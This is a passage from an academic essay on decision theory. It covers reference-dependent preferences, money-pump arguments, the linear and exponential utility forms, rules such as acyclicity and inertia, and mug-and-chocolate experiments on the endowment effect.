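where a(c) is positive. Setting x to zero shows that b(c) = u(c). Swapping x and c leaves the left side unchanged, so

a(c)u(x) + u(c) = a(x)u(c) + u(x).

It follows that [a(c) − 1]/u(c) = [a(x) − 1]/u(x) for all x and c other than zero. This ratio must be the same for every amount. If we call it δ, then a(c) = 1 + δu(c), and the condition becomes

u(x + c) = u(x) + u(c) + δu(x)u(c).

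This is Luce's formula with ordinary addition in place of joint receipt. A change of unit turns any positive δ into 1 and any negative δ into −1. If δ is zero, an increasing u must be a straight line. Otherwise 1 + δu turns sums into products, so u must be exponential. Up to a choice of unit, the only increasing functions that satisfy the formula are therefore αx, e^(αx) − 1 and 1 − e^(−αx). These are Luce's forms for his three types when receiving two sums of money together is equivalent to receiving their total.

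The mathematics goes back to at least 1959, when Johann Pfanzagl proposed the condition that adding a fixed sum to every prize in a gamble should raise the gamble's sure equivalent by that sum. *Compound Invariance Implies Prospect Theory for Simple Prospects* (Bleichrodt, Kothiyal and colleagues, 2013) includes the linear-exponential family among the classical results on expected utility. But the link between Luce's types and protection from money pumps is inferred here, and Luce did not claim it.

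The two options from the redescription pump provide a check. S is 1,500 for sure and G is an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. The table gives their utilities when the agent's status quo is 1,000 and when it is 2,000.

| Utility of a change x | S from 1,000 | G from 1,000 | S from 2,000 | G from 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 500 | 500 | −500 | −500 |
| 1 − e^(−0.001x) | 0.39 | 0.32 | −0.65 | −0.86 |
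| e^(0.001x) − 1 | 0.65 | 0.86 | −0.39 | −0.32 |
| √x for gains, −√(−x) for losses | 22.4 | 15.8 | −22.4 | −15.8 |

The linear agent is indifferent at both levels. The risk-averse exponential agent prefers S at both levels, and the risk-seeking one prefers G. Only the square-root agent's preference changes with the level. Each exponential agent also values G at the same final amount from either level. For the risk-averse one, that amount is about 1,380, so it would pay up to 120 to swap G for S and would never pay to swap back.

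With a square-root utility function, an agent's choice can depend on the reference point even when there are no losses. Suppose the agent can take 1,600 for sure or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,500. Counting from zero, it values the sure amount at 40 and the gamble at about 40.8, so it gambles. Counting from 1,000, it values them at about 24.5 and 19.4, so it takes the sure amount.

Loss aversion also fails. A function with a kink at zero puts the kink at a different final amount each time the status quo moves, while the linear and exponential functions have no kink. Weighting gains and losses differently causes the same problem, even if utility is a straight line. Suppose the earlier agent, which squares the probability of a gain but not of a loss, can choose between a final amount of 1,500 for sure and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,100. From a status quo of 1,000, the sure amount is worth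 500 and the gamble 275, so the agent chooses the sure amount. From 2,100, they are worth −600 and −550, so it chooses the gamble.

An agent whose utility passes the test therefore has one transitive ranking of final amounts, and neither the redescription pump nor the trade pump can exploit it. The agent still describes outcomes as gains and losses from the status quo, but the status quo no longer influences its choices.

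Another way to make the description harmless is to use a different utility function at each status quo. For instance, an agent with wealth w can value a change x at ln(w + x), updating w whenever its wealth changes. This works with any utility function, but the agent is then simply valuing final wealth.

### The price of a harmless status quo

An agent with a linear or exponential utility function responds to a given bet the same way however rich it is. This is the assumption behind Rabin's calibration theorem. Suppose a risk-averse exponential agent is indifferent to an even bet to lose $100 or win $110. Its exponent must be about 0.00091, and it will refuse any even bet with a possible loss of about $763 or more, whatever the prize. A smaller exponent removes this absurdity, but the agent will then accept the small bet.

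So an agent that wants to treat changes in wealth alike at every level of wealth must be almost neutral about small risks, turn down very favorable large bets, or let its ranking of final amounts depend on its current wealth. Kahneman and Tversky's respondents seem to have done the last.

Luce's suggestion that richer people have smaller exponents creates a similar problem if it also holds for one person who gets richer. Suppose an agent has an exponent of 0.001 when its status quo is 1,000 and 0.0005 when its status quo is 2,000. It finds G as good as a sure 1,380 in the first case and a sure 1,438 in the second, so it prefers a sure 1,400 to G at the lower status quo but prefers G at the higher one. The utility function is exponential in both cases, but the redescription pump works again because the exponent has changed.

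A harmless status quo also doesn't protect an agent that evaluates related gambles separately. If two gambles are independent and the weights are true probabilities, the exponential agent can evaluate each one separately, combine the results with Luce's formula, and get the same answer as if it had first merged the gambles into one. For such cases, this removes an irrational element of the 1990 theory. But if the agent treats offsetting gambles as independent, it can still sell them at a sure loss, as the agent with squared weights did with its tickets for heads and tails.

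### Whose utility function it is

In the 2011 article, Luce objects to the common statement that decision makers maximise a utility function. He writes that the representation is "not a creature of the decision maker but of the scientist". People have preferences, which presumably come from complicated processes in their brains. If those preferences meet certain conditions, a scientist can represent them with numbers, but people need not have those numbers in their heads.

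Several utility scales can describe the same choices. We described the risk-averse agent who values a coin toss for $100 at $38 as having an exponential utility function. We could instead say that its utility is the number of dollars and that it evaluates gambles by a more complicated rule, which averages e^(−0.01x) over the outcomes, takes the logarithm and divides by −0.01. This also gives $38. The agent's choices therefore determine the shape of its utility function only once we have fixed the rule for evaluating gambles.

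Luce's view fits less well with his hopes for comparing people. He takes equal values of U to mean that a richer and a poorer person get the same satisfaction. But if the numbers are the scientist's summary of each person's choices, equal numbers don't show that the two people feel the same. In a 1951 passage that Wakker quotes, the economist Kenneth Arrow warned against reading the utilities in theories of risk as "some intrinsic amount of good in the outcome".

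Philosophers have had a parallel debate about beliefs. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, showed that preferences that fit probabilistic beliefs also fit beliefs that break the laws of probability. His example replaces each probability p with a degree of belief of 9p + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. The agent multiplies each outcome's utility by the degree of belief in that outcome, subtracts the utility, and adds up the results. A fair coin toss with a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected utility of 5. Under Zynda's rule, heads has a degree of belief of 5.5, and the toss has a value of 5.5 × 10 − 10 = 45. Every gamble gets nine times its expected utility, so the ranking is the same.

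*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes two reactions to such examples. Constructivists hold that preferences come first and probabilities only describe them, so all the descriptions are equivalent. Realists hold that beliefs exist independently and help to cause preferences. A realist can still accept Zynda's numbers as another notation for the same beliefs, as with the two ways of recording length. But to a realist, some descriptions that yield the same preferences would differ in meaning. One might attribute an agent's choices entirely to its beliefs and desires, and another to different beliefs combined with a special attitude to risk.

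Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, side with the realists and draw a sceptical conclusion. They point out that a bank machine can be represented as a tireless human teller without being one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they treat as dispositions to act, stay the same, so he now wants to put Irene Adler in danger but still acts to keep her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his mind.

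A theorist could avoid this by defining utility as whatever numbers fit the agent's preferences. But Meacham and Weisberg point out that any agent with such utilities maximises them automatically, so advising the agent to do so would be empty. In their example, a reference point seems to affect people's choices. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. A theorist could always say that these people have a special love of a bargain. But utilities that fit every such habit no longer represent what people want in the ordinary sense, and advice to maximise them is again empty.

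A money pump can work even if the agent has no utility function in its head. Gustafsson's job candidate loses $60 because of the swaps she accepts, whatever mental process produced them. An exploiter has to know which offers an agent will take, and in what order, but not why. Luce's view therefore doesn't affect the prediction of a sure loss. It also doesn't affect the linear-or-exponential result, which can be stated entirely in terms of choices. If an agent ranks gambles on changes by expected utility and ranks them the same way from every status quo, then its sure equivalents must follow one of the three patterns.

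Luce's view does weaken two inferences that people draw from the argument. One is that an agent which avoids every pump must contain some quantity that it is trying to increase. The other is that an agent's choices show whether paying a fee was bad for it. Whether the fee was bad depends on what the agent cares about, as with the merry-go-round. Coherent choices also don't show that an agent is doing well. After his injury, Holmes has coherent preferences and no exploiter could pump him, yet everything he does defeats his wishes.

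## The case that reference-dependent agents can protect themselves

The agents in the money pumps so far accept any trade that looks good from their current reference point. An agent could value gains and losses without being so easy to exploit. Its preferences might never form a cycle, it might refuse to trade without a clear reason, or it might consider what trades could come later before accepting one.

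### A ban on cycles

Munro and Sugden describe trading with a relation R between bundles of goods. They write x R y if an agent that holds y, and measures gains and losses from y, is willing to swap it for x, and x P y if the agent strictly prefers to swap. Each comparison starts from what the agent holds at the time, so R need not behave like an ordinary preference. For example, an agent may refuse to swap a mug for a chocolate bar when it holds the mug, and refuse the reverse swap when it holds the chocolate, in which case R holds in neither direction.

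Apart from a continuity condition, their only condition connecting different reference points is a ban on cycles called weak acyclicity. If a series of swaps the agent is willing to make leads from x to y, the agent must not strictly prefer to swap y for x. This rules out the three-good cycle, because the agent in that example strictly prefers the trade that returns it to the start.

The ban leaves plenty of room for status quo bias. Munro and Sugden give a family of utility functions that satisfy it, and a simple limiting case shows how they work. An agent that holds r₁ units of one good and r₂ of another is willing to swap them for x₁ and x₂ if

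r₁/x₁ + r₂/x₂ ≤ 2,

and the lower the sum, the better it likes the swap. Suppose it holds (4, 4). It accepts (7, 3), because 4/7 + 4/3 is about 1.90. It refuses (9, 2), because 4/9 + 4/2 is about 2.44. But if it held (9, 2), it would refuse (4, 4) too, since 9/4 + 2/4 = 2.75. It keeps whichever of these two bundles it happens to have.

This agent can't trade in a cycle. The average of two positive numbers is never less than the square root of their product, so if the sum above is at most 2, then r₁r₂ is at most x₁x₂. Every swap the agent strictly prefers therefore raises the product of its two holdings, and no swap it accepts lowers it. Munro and Sugden call a ranking like this one, by product, the agent's long-run preference. The status quo still makes the agent refuse some swaps that would raise the product.

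The agent's final holdings still depend on how someone divides up the offers. It refuses to go from (4, 4) to (9, 2) in one trade but would accept the same change in five equal steps, each of which adds about 18% to the first good and removes about 13% of the second.

*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) gives a shorter condition, covering only pairs of options. If an agent would swap y for x, then once it holds x it must find x at least as good as y. The agent in the three-good cycle meets this condition. Its first trade has a value of 0.30, and reversing it immediately would have a value of about −0.99. An exploiter can still pump the agent by leading it through a third bundle, so a useful ban has to cover cycles of any length.

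### Utility within limits

Masatlioglu and Ok (2013), in *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments*, reach a similar result for options of any kind. Under their weak axiom of status quo bias, being the status quo can help an option but can't hurt it. The axiom has two parts. If the agent would leave x for y, it would also be willing to choose y over x when it holds neither. If it would choose y over x when it holds neither, it would also choose y when it already holds y.

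They add three axioms: the agent must choose consistently as long as its status quo stays the same, it must ignore a status quo that is worse than everything else on offer, and its choices must be continuous. Together, the four axioms imply that the agent has an ordinary utility function U and, for each status quo x, a set Q(x) of options it is prepared to consider. It chooses the available option in Q(x) with the highest U. If Q(x) is small, the agent rarely moves, and if Q(x) contains everything, it behaves like the agent of standard theory. Because it never moves to an option with a lower U, it can't strictly prefer to complete a cycle.

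Loss aversion does not guarantee this kind of status quo bias, because owning an option can make it less attractive to a loss-averse agent. Masatlioglu and Ok consider an agent that values gaining a mug at 1, losing one at −2, and gaining m dollars at m^0.8. Starting with nothing, it can choose a mug and $100, or $103. The first is worth 1 + 100^0.8, or about 40.81, and the second about 40.76, so it takes the mug and $100. It is then offered the $103 in exchange. It would lose the mug, at −2, and gain $3, at about 2.41, so it swaps.

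An exploiter could profit from this because the agent will give up the mug for as little as $2.38, which leaves it with $102.38 when it could have had $103. The agent ends up with less money than it turned down a moment earlier, though it hasn't returned to its starting point.

### Regret without a cycle

Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, proposes the condition that an agent should not choose one of two prospects and then, once the chosen one has become its reference point, wish it had chosen the other. Kıbrıs, Masatlioglu and Suleymanov (2021), in *A Random Reference Model*, state a similar condition, under which an agent that prefers x to y when z is the reference point must also prefer x to y when x is the reference point.

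This rules out cycles if the agent has a complete, strict ranking from each reference point. Suppose it would swap A for B, B for C and C for A. With A as its reference point, it ranks B above A, because it would swap A for B. It must also rank C above B, because otherwise it would still prefer B to C when it held B, and would refuse to swap B for C. So it ranks C above A. But then it would also prefer C to A when it held C, and would refuse to swap C for A, which contradicts the assumption. The same steps work for longer cycles.

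The ban on regret is stronger than the ban on cycles. The agent with the formula r₁/x₁ + r₂/x₂ satisfies the ban on cycles but can still regret a choice. Suppose it holds (10, 1) and can choose (9, 4) or (7, 6). The sums are about 1.36 and 1.60, and it prefers the smaller, so it takes (9, 4). Measured from (9, 4), the sum for (7, 6) is about 1.95, compared with 2 for staying put, so it now wants to swap. It will give up as much as 0.4 units of the second good to do so, which leaves it with (7, 5.6) when it could have had (7, 6).

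Masatlioglu and Ok's weak axiom also allows an agent at z to consider x but not y, move to x, and then consider y and find it better. Their stronger axiom rules this out by requiring that if the agent chooses y from some set while holding x, then y is its only choice from that set when it holds y. With finitely many options, such an agent behaves as if it scored each option on several criteria. It leaves the status quo only for an option that does at least as well on every criterion, and among those options it picks the one with the highest total score.

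Some agents choose at random, perhaps because they don't always notice every option. Kovach and Suleymanov (2023), in *Reference Dependence and Random Attention*, require that if each move in a series has some chance of happening, the agent never moves from the last option back to the first. Someone who might leave Michigan for New York, and New York for California, must never leave California for Michigan. The agent in their model may overlook a good offer, but it always notices what it already has, so it never moves to something it likes less.

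### Principles of rationality or repairs

Munro and Sugden give several reasons for their ban. It extends an axiom that Samuelson used to rule out cycles in standard consumer theory. Each step of a cycle leads away from the status quo, which people are reluctant to leave. Munro and Sugden also suggest that people who trade in markets would learn not to have preferences that others can exploit. These are all reasons to expect people's preferences to conform to the ban, but only the appeal to exploitation shows that an agent whose preferences violate it has made a mistake.

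That appeal also limits the ban's value as a defence. Munro and Sugden write that money-pump arguments "have no force" against their theory, which is true because their theory assumes there are no cycles. They have shown that some reference-dependent agents are safe from money pumps. A critic can agree and add that the money pump is the reason to be one of those agents. Apesteguia and Ballester use it this way, to motivate the absence of cycles as one of the first requirements of rationality.

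Sagi's condition is easier to defend as a principle, because an agent that violates it may pay for an option it could have had for free. But Sagi shows that it rules out cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of prospect theory, which weights gains and losses separately. It also rules out any theory in which the agent always wants a little more of something and has smooth indifference curves from every reference point. Munro and Sugden's example has smooth curves, which fits the regret found above.

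The protection therefore limits how an agent's choices can depend on a reference point. In Masatlioglu and Ok's model, the agent ranks all options by a utility function that does not depend on gains or losses, and the status quo only restricts which options the agent will consider. Masatlioglu and Ok describe this as bounded rationality. Such an agent is very different from one that simply values outcomes at v(x − r). However, none of these conditions requires independence, so an agent can satisfy all of them without maximising expected utility.

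### Options the agent does not rank

Status quo bias is also linked to incomplete preferences. Bleichrodt (2007), in *Reference-dependent utility with shifting reference points and incomplete preferences*, considers an agent that can always keep its reference point. Suppose its present job pays €80,000 with 20 minutes of travel a day, and the alternatives pay €50,000 with 30 minutes and €60,000 with 60 minutes. The agent will always keep its present job, so no choice it makes from there can reveal which alternative it prefers. If preferences are whatever choices reveal, it has no preference between them. Its ranking covers every pair in which at least one option is as good as the reference point, but no other pairs.

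Bleichrodt (2009), in *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences*, extends this to choices under uncertainty and stresses that the incompleteness differs from the usual kind, which comes from indecision, confusion or lack of information. An exploiter also cannot use it, because the agent always has something better than the two options it fails to rank and so never picks either.

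A medical example in the 2007 paper is closer to the gaps that matter. A patient with 40 years to live with rheumatoid arthritis says that 30 years in full health would be just as good. If the same patient is told that he has 30 healthy years left, he typically wants more than 40 years with arthritis in exchange. Bleichrodt attributes the difference to a shift in reference point combined with loss aversion. If the patient wants 45 years, he would refuse to swap 30 healthy years for 41 with arthritis, and would also refuse the reverse swap. Adding a month to the 41 years changes neither refusal, whereas if he were indifferent between the two prospects, the extra month should make him prefer the longer life with arthritis.

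Theorists call this a preferential gap, and it is what the money pump against completeness exploits. Let A be a mug and a dollar, A⁻ the mug alone, and B a box of chocolates. The agent prefers A to A⁻, of course, but has no preference between A and B or between A⁻ and B. It starts with A:

1. The exploiter offers B for A. The agent doesn't prefer A, so it may accept.
2. The exploiter offers A⁻ for B. The agent doesn't prefer B, so it may accept again.

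It now has the mug without the dollar. The agent's preferences allowed it to trade but, unlike the job candidate's cyclic preferences, did not require it to.

### Inertia and its costs

One reply is to add a rule for choices where the agent's preferences don't rank the options. Under this rule, called inertia, the agent keeps the status quo unless it strictly prefers an alternative. It refuses B at the first step and keeps its dollar. If its strict preferences are transitive and stay the same, no series of trades can leave it worse off, because each trade takes it to something it strictly prefers. Masatlioglu and Ok trace a related idea to the economist Truman Bewley, and their agent with several criteria behaves in much the same way.

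The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed a more permissive rule, under which an agent never chooses an option that is strictly worse than one it has already turned down. The agent may swap A for B, but it must then refuse A⁻ because it has given up A. It ends with the chocolates, which it doesn't consider worse than what it started with. Unlike inertia, which requires the agent to know only what it has, this rule requires it to remember what it has turned down.

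Neither rule helps against the three-good cycle if the agent looks no further than the next trade. The agent strictly prefers each trade when it makes it, so inertia allows all three. Thornley's rule requires a fixed sense of "worse", but this agent's ranking changes with each swap. With the third bundle as its reference point, the agent ranks the starting bundle higher, even after a fee.

Inertia can also make the agent miss a free improvement. Suppose it holds A⁻, the mug alone, and can reach A only through B. One person will give it the chocolates for the mug, and another will give it a mug and a dollar for the chocolates. The agent doesn't strictly prefer B to A⁻, so it refuses the first swap and never gets the dollar. It would refuse the second swap even if it had the chocolates. If a third person offered A directly for A⁻ and a 50-cent fee, the agent would pay, although the route through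 B costs nothing.

An agent could compare the end of a whole plan with what it has now. It would then see that two swaps lead from A⁻ to A, and make the first. But once it holds B, inertia would keep it there unless it is also willing to carry out the rest of its plan. Thornley's rule allows both swaps but doesn't require either, so an agent that follows it may get the dollar or stop halfway.

Gustafsson does not accept such rules as a defence of incomplete preferences. He relies on a principle about decision trees, which are diagrams of the choices an agent may face and where each one leads. The principle extends consequentialism to branches that the agent's own choices have closed, so whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Suppose two agents have the same preferences, and each holds the chocolates and can swap them for the mug. The first gave up a mug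 and a dollar to get the chocolates, while the second received them as a present. Thornley's rule forbids the first agent to swap but permits the second to, though their prospects are identical. On Gustafsson's principle, if the swap is permissible for one, it is permissible for both, and the first agent may then move from A to A⁻ without making an irrational choice at any step.

The argument depends on this principle, which looks plausible when the past makes no difference to what the agent cares about. But someone who knows that she gave up a mug and a dollar has information about how her choices fit together, and it isn't obvious that rationality requires her to ignore it. Inertia is harder to attack on these grounds because it depends on what the agent holds now. Still, a critic can ask why holding something should break the tie when the agent has no preference for it. The rule also gives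 no guidance if the agent must choose between A and B while holding neither.

If an agent may have preferential gaps and handle them with a sensible rule, the first step of Gustafsson's case for transitivity and independence fails.

### Looking ahead

An agent with foresight can protect itself without a special rule by reasoning backwards from the last offer, as the job candidate did in the simplest version of her pump. Theorists call this backward induction.

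In the three-good cycle, call the bundles A = (10, 10, 10), B = (11, 8, 11) and C = (12, 9, 9). With the same value function as before, the agent's values depend on what it holds:

| Agent holds | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.99 |
| B | −0.99 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | −0.99 | 0 |

Suppose the agent knows the three offers in advance, each trade carries a fee of 0.04 units of a fourth good, and a refusal ends the series. If the agent held C, it would pay to return to A. Moving from B to C would therefore lead it back to A, which has a value of about −0.99 measured from B even before the fees, so at B it will refuse to trade. This means the first trade takes it from A only as far as B, which has a value of about 0.06 measured from A after the fee. The agent makes that trade and then stops, having paid one fee for a bundle it wanted.

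This works only if the agent predicts how its own reference point will shift. Suppose it reasons backwards but assumes it will always value things as it does now. At A, it expects it would refuse C if it held B, so it takes B. At B, it expects it would refuse A if it held C, so it takes C. At C, it takes A. It has paid all three fees despite planning ahead at every step. Munro and Sugden cite evidence from Loewenstein and Adler that people fail to predict such changes, and the traders in Munro and Sugden's theory don't try to.

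The agent must also know about every offer in advance. If three merchants turn up in different weeks, each with a single offer that the agent did not expect, it will accept all three and complete the cycle. No merchant has to intend this or know about the others.

Under these assumptions, no money pump in the strict sense can work on an agent with foresight if the series of offers is finite, the agent can refuse any offer without penalty, and its reference point is always what it holds. If the agent still holds its starting bundle at the last offer, it can refuse and keep that bundle, which has a value of zero relative to its reference point. At the offer before that, it can also refuse and be sure of at least zero, and so on back to the first offer. So it will leave its starting bundle only for a series of trades whose result it values at zero or more. A money pump would leave it with its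 starting bundle minus a fee, which it values below zero.

### Pumps designed to beat foresight

In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz described a pump that foresight can't stop, because the exploiter keeps making offers even if the agent refuses. For example, the job candidate prefers contract C to A, B to C, and A to B, each time by more than the $20 fee. The dean comes back three times, whether or not she accepted the earlier offers, and always offers the contract she prefers to the one she holds.

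She will accept on his last visit. On the second visit, accepting would therefore leave her two steps along her cycle, and refusing would leave her one step along. She prefers the contract two steps along, so she accepts. On the first visit, accepting would take her three steps along, back to A, and refusing would take her two steps along, to B. She prefers A to B, so she accepts then too. She pays $60 to get back to A even though she foresees all of this.

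The reference-dependent agent, by contrast, accepts only on a merchant's last visit and pays one fee, however many visits it expects. Suppose the merchant comes three times, each time offering the next bundle in the cycle. The agent will accept on the last visit, so accepting on the second would take it two steps along the cycle, while refusing would take it one. Measured from its current bundle, two steps along has a value of −0.99 and one step has a value of 0.30, so it refuses. The same reasoning applies on the first visit.

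Unlike the candidate, whose ranking is cyclic at a single time, the agent in the three-good cycle has a transitive ranking at every moment, as each row of the table shows. Only its movements from row to row form a cycle. The calculation uses backward induction, which has to start from a last visit, so it fails if the merchant might keep coming back forever.

Rabinowicz's pump also has a weakness against its original target. To decide what to do on the first visit, the candidate must consider how she would choose after a refusal. But by backward induction, refusing would be irrational, so she has to assume that she would choose rationally right after choosing irrationally. In *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (2020), Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid this problem with a pump in which every rational choice ends the series. The dean's reordered offers, which start with A minus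 a fee, have this form.

That pump doesn't work either, as long as the reference point is what the agent holds. Each refusal leaves the agent with A, so its reference point stays at A, and accepting an offer ends the series. The agent therefore makes every choice from the same transitive ranking. It waits for the best offer, or keeps A if no offer is better, and never pays merely to keep A.

### Paying to bind oneself

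A changed version does catch it. Suppose the agent holds A and knows that a merchant will make these offers:

1. B for a fee of 0.04 units of the fourth good, after which he leaves.
2. If it refuses, B for free.
3. If it takes the free B, C for free.

Once the agent held B, it would take C. Measured from A, C has a value of −0.99, so the agent would refuse the free B and keep A. The paid B has a value of 0.06, so the agent accepts the first offer. It could have got B for free by taking the second offer and refusing the third, but it knows it wouldn't refuse the third.

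The money-pump argument assumes stable preferences, but this agent's preferences change. Although the agent at A seems to be knowingly paying for what it could have had for free, it is paying to prevent a later choice that it now dislikes, as people pay to have their savings locked up. It may not be good to have preferences that change in this way, but it is much less clear that paying is a mistake for an agent that has them.

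Foresight can be more expensive when someone else controls the reference point. Suppose the square-root agent from the redescription pump holds a sure 1,500 and measures outcomes from 1,000. It foresees that an exploiter will get it to measure from 2,000 and then offer to swap the 1,500 for an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, for a fee of 120. It also foresees that it will accept. Measured from 1,000, the gamble minus the fee has a value of only about 9.4, while the sure 1,500 has a value of about 22.4. The agent would therefore pay up to about 412 now for a promise that the exploiter will leave it alone, whereas without foresight it would have lost only the 120. It could keep the full 1,500 by refusing the later offer.

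The guarantee above doesn't apply here, because the reference point moves while the agent keeps the same thing. But the example requires an odd kind of agent, one that can see exactly how a new description will change its choice and still can't ignore the description.

An agent could also avoid these payments by resolute choice, a policy that the philosopher Edward McClennen defended. A resolute agent makes the best plan it can at the start and keeps to it, even if it later prefers something else. In the merchant's series, it would plan to take the free B and refuse C, and then do so. The square-root agent would resolve to keep its 1,500 and pay nothing.

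Gustafsson's principle about decision trees also counts against this. At B, the agent can reach B or C, and it prefers C. Its earlier plan belongs to a part of the tree it has left, so on his view the plan gives it no reason to keep B. Resolute choice is easier to defend for the candidate with cyclic preferences, who can see at the outset that abandoning her plan will cost her money by her own unchanged standards. The reference-dependent agent must accept a loss by its present standards to follow the standards it had before the trade. It has a good reason to do so if it regards the shift of reference point as a distortion, but a much weaker one if it regards each new reference point as a sound basis for judging gains and losses.

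Avoiding exploitation doesn't settle whether the preferences are reasonable. Levy, in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, points out that the familiar objections to the money pump show how an agent can escape the threat without removing the irrationality the argument was meant to expose. The candidate's preferences are still cyclic if she refuses to deal with the dean. Levy argues that parallel objections also apply to a newer version of the pump, in which all the trades happen at once. Similarly, a reference-dependent agent that looks ahead can keep its money without its preferences becoming any more reasonable. A critic who thinks it irrational to value the same bundle differently after each trade will need an argument that doesn't depend on the agent's losses.

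## What experiments on people show

The trade pump works only on someone who is willing to trade, whose reference point moves soon after each trade, and who doesn't foresee the move. Economists and psychologists have tested all three conditions, mostly in experiments with coffee mugs.

### How quickly ownership changes a choice

In *The Endowment Effect and Evidence of Nonreversible Indifference Curves*, Knetsch (1989) gave some people a coffee mug and others a chocolate bar, then offered each of them a swap a few minutes later. A third group started with nothing and chose between the two. According to Coglode's *Ownership Bias*, 218 people took part. Ericson and Fuster (2013) report in their review, *The Endowment Effect*, that 90% of those who started with chocolate kept it, while 11% of those who started with a mug swapped it for chocolate. In the third group, 44% chose chocolate.

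If ownership made no difference and half the people started with each item, half of them should have traded, whatever their tastes. For example, if 80% preferred the mug, 80% of the chocolate owners and 20% of the mug owners would have traded. In fact, 90% of one group and 89% of the other kept their item, so only about one in ten people traded. If the groups were alike, at least 79% of people (90 + 89 − 100) would have kept whichever item they got.

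Munro and Sugden infer that reference points adjust within minutes, as the trade pump requires. They also see possible myopia in a mug owner's refusal to trade for chocolate that he would prefer to the mug almost as soon as he had it. But an exploiter can gain little from this, because someone who would refuse to swap either item for the other never starts a cycle between them.

People show the same reluctance when they set prices. In a 1990 experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, people randomly chosen to receive a mug wanted around $7 to sell it, while people without one would pay around $3. There was no such gap for tokens that participants could redeem for a fixed sum, so they seem to have understood the trading rules. A dealer can profit by selling someone a mug and buying it back only if the customer pays more for it than she later asks, but in this experiment owners asked for more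 than non-owners would pay.

Owners who didn't trade may still have lost something. Judging by Knetsch's third group, 56% of people prefer the mug, yet only 10% of the chocolate owners traded for one. So about 46% of the chocolate owners kept chocolate they would have turned down in a free choice. How much they lost is unclear because, as Ericson and Fuster point out, a small change in preference can produce a large change in choices when people are nearly indifferent between two items.

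### Whether people foresee the change

In *A Bias in the Prediction of Tastes*, Loewenstein and Adler (1995) tested whether people know that they will become attached to what they receive. In both experiments, people without an object underestimated how much they would value it once they had it.

Economists call this projection bias, the tendency to expect future preferences to be closer to present ones than they will be. It also appears outside the laboratory. In a 2007 study of catalogue orders, Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang found that the current temperature has too much influence on purchases of winter clothes. Their estimates suggest that buyers foresee only about half of the change in their tastes.

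That would not protect the agent in the three-good cycle. Suppose it holds bundle B and wonders whether it would swap C for A once it held C. Measured from C, the swap has a value of 0.30. Measured from B, A is worse than C by 1.29. If the agent gives both measurements equal weight, it values the swap at ½ × 0.30 − ½ × 1.29, or about −0.49, and wrongly expects to keep C. It therefore accepts C, then A, and completes the cycle. Even without fees, it would predict the swap only if it gave the value measured from C more than 81% of the weight.

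### Ownership or expectation

Kőszegi and Rabin take the reference point to be what a person recently expected, which may differ from what she owns. In *Randomizing Endowments* (2014), Goette, Harms and Sprenger tested this with 930 people in Lausanne. Sellers received a university mug, and buyers received 10 Swiss francs, then worth about $10. Each stated the price at which they would trade. In most groups, they also knew that with some probability the exchange would happen whatever price they stated.

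At a probability of 50%, a seller who hopes to keep her mug and a buyer who hopes to keep his money both expect an even chance of ending up with the mug or the money. If expectations set the reference point, the two should name the same price. At higher probabilities, the buyer is more likely than the seller to end up with the mug, so he should value it more than she does.

The size of the predicted change depends only on the gap between the prices without forced exchange. Let M be the mug's value apart from gains and losses, and suppose sellers then ask gM and buyers offer M/g. With a probability p of forced exchange, Goette and colleagues' formula for the seller's price becomes

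M × [g − p(g − 1)] / [1 + p(g − 1)],

and the buyer's price is M multiplied by the same fraction turned upside down. The average prices without forced exchange give M ≈ 5.57 francs and g ≈ 1.25. The predictions below follow from these two numbers, and the observed prices are averages from the first 465 participants.

| Chance of forced exchange | Sellers, predicted | Sellers, observed | Buyers, predicted | Buyers, observed |
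|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 6.96 | – | 4.45 |
| 25% | 6.22 | 7.06 | 4.98 | 3.65 |
| 50% | 5.57 | 6.40 | 5.57 | 3.73 |
| 75% | 4.98 | 7.07 | 6.22 | 4.08 |

The gap between buyers' and sellers' prices neither closed nor reversed. In a second version, 228 law students learned about the forced exchange before they saw the mug. As the probability of the exchange rose from 25% to 75%, buyers raised their offers by 1.40 francs, from 3.24 to 4.64, while sellers lowered their prices only from 5.99 to 5.41. The gap should have shrunk by about 2.50 francs, so Goette and colleagues, who treat the sellers' prices as stable, count the buyers' rise as about half of the predicted effect. In a third version, which set the price at random, sellers still asked 2.13 francs more than buyers offered when the exchange was 99% certain. Goette and colleagues suggest projection bias as an explanation, meaning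 that buyers may only partly imagine how they will feel once they have a mug.

People were harder to exploit than predicted. Under the predictions, someone who thought she would probably get a mug would pay up to 6.22 francs for it, and someone who thought she would probably lose it would sell it for 4.98. A dealer who could move the same person from the first expectation to the second could sell her the mug and buy it back at a profit, but at the observed prices he would lose money.

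Other tests of the expectations account have produced conflicting results. In *Is the Endowment Effect a Reference Effect?*, Heffetz and List (2011) treated a mug and a pen alike except for how likely people thought they were to own each one. They found no evidence that expectations alone produce any of Knetsch's effect. Ericson and Fuster (2011), however, found that people who were less likely to be allowed to swap an item were keener to keep it. Goette and colleagues reply that such tests are not decisive, because the chance of a swap does not affect someone who already expects to keep what she has.

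### When the status quo is a gamble

In *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect*, Costa-Gomes and Gerasimou (2021) asked students at St Andrews to choose once between two lotteries. Lottery A paid £2, £4 or £6, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. Lottery B had the same average payoff but was riskier and had a larger top prize. Of 74 students who started with neither lottery, 34% chose B. Another 59 received a printed card for B a couple of minutes before they chose, and 61% kept it.

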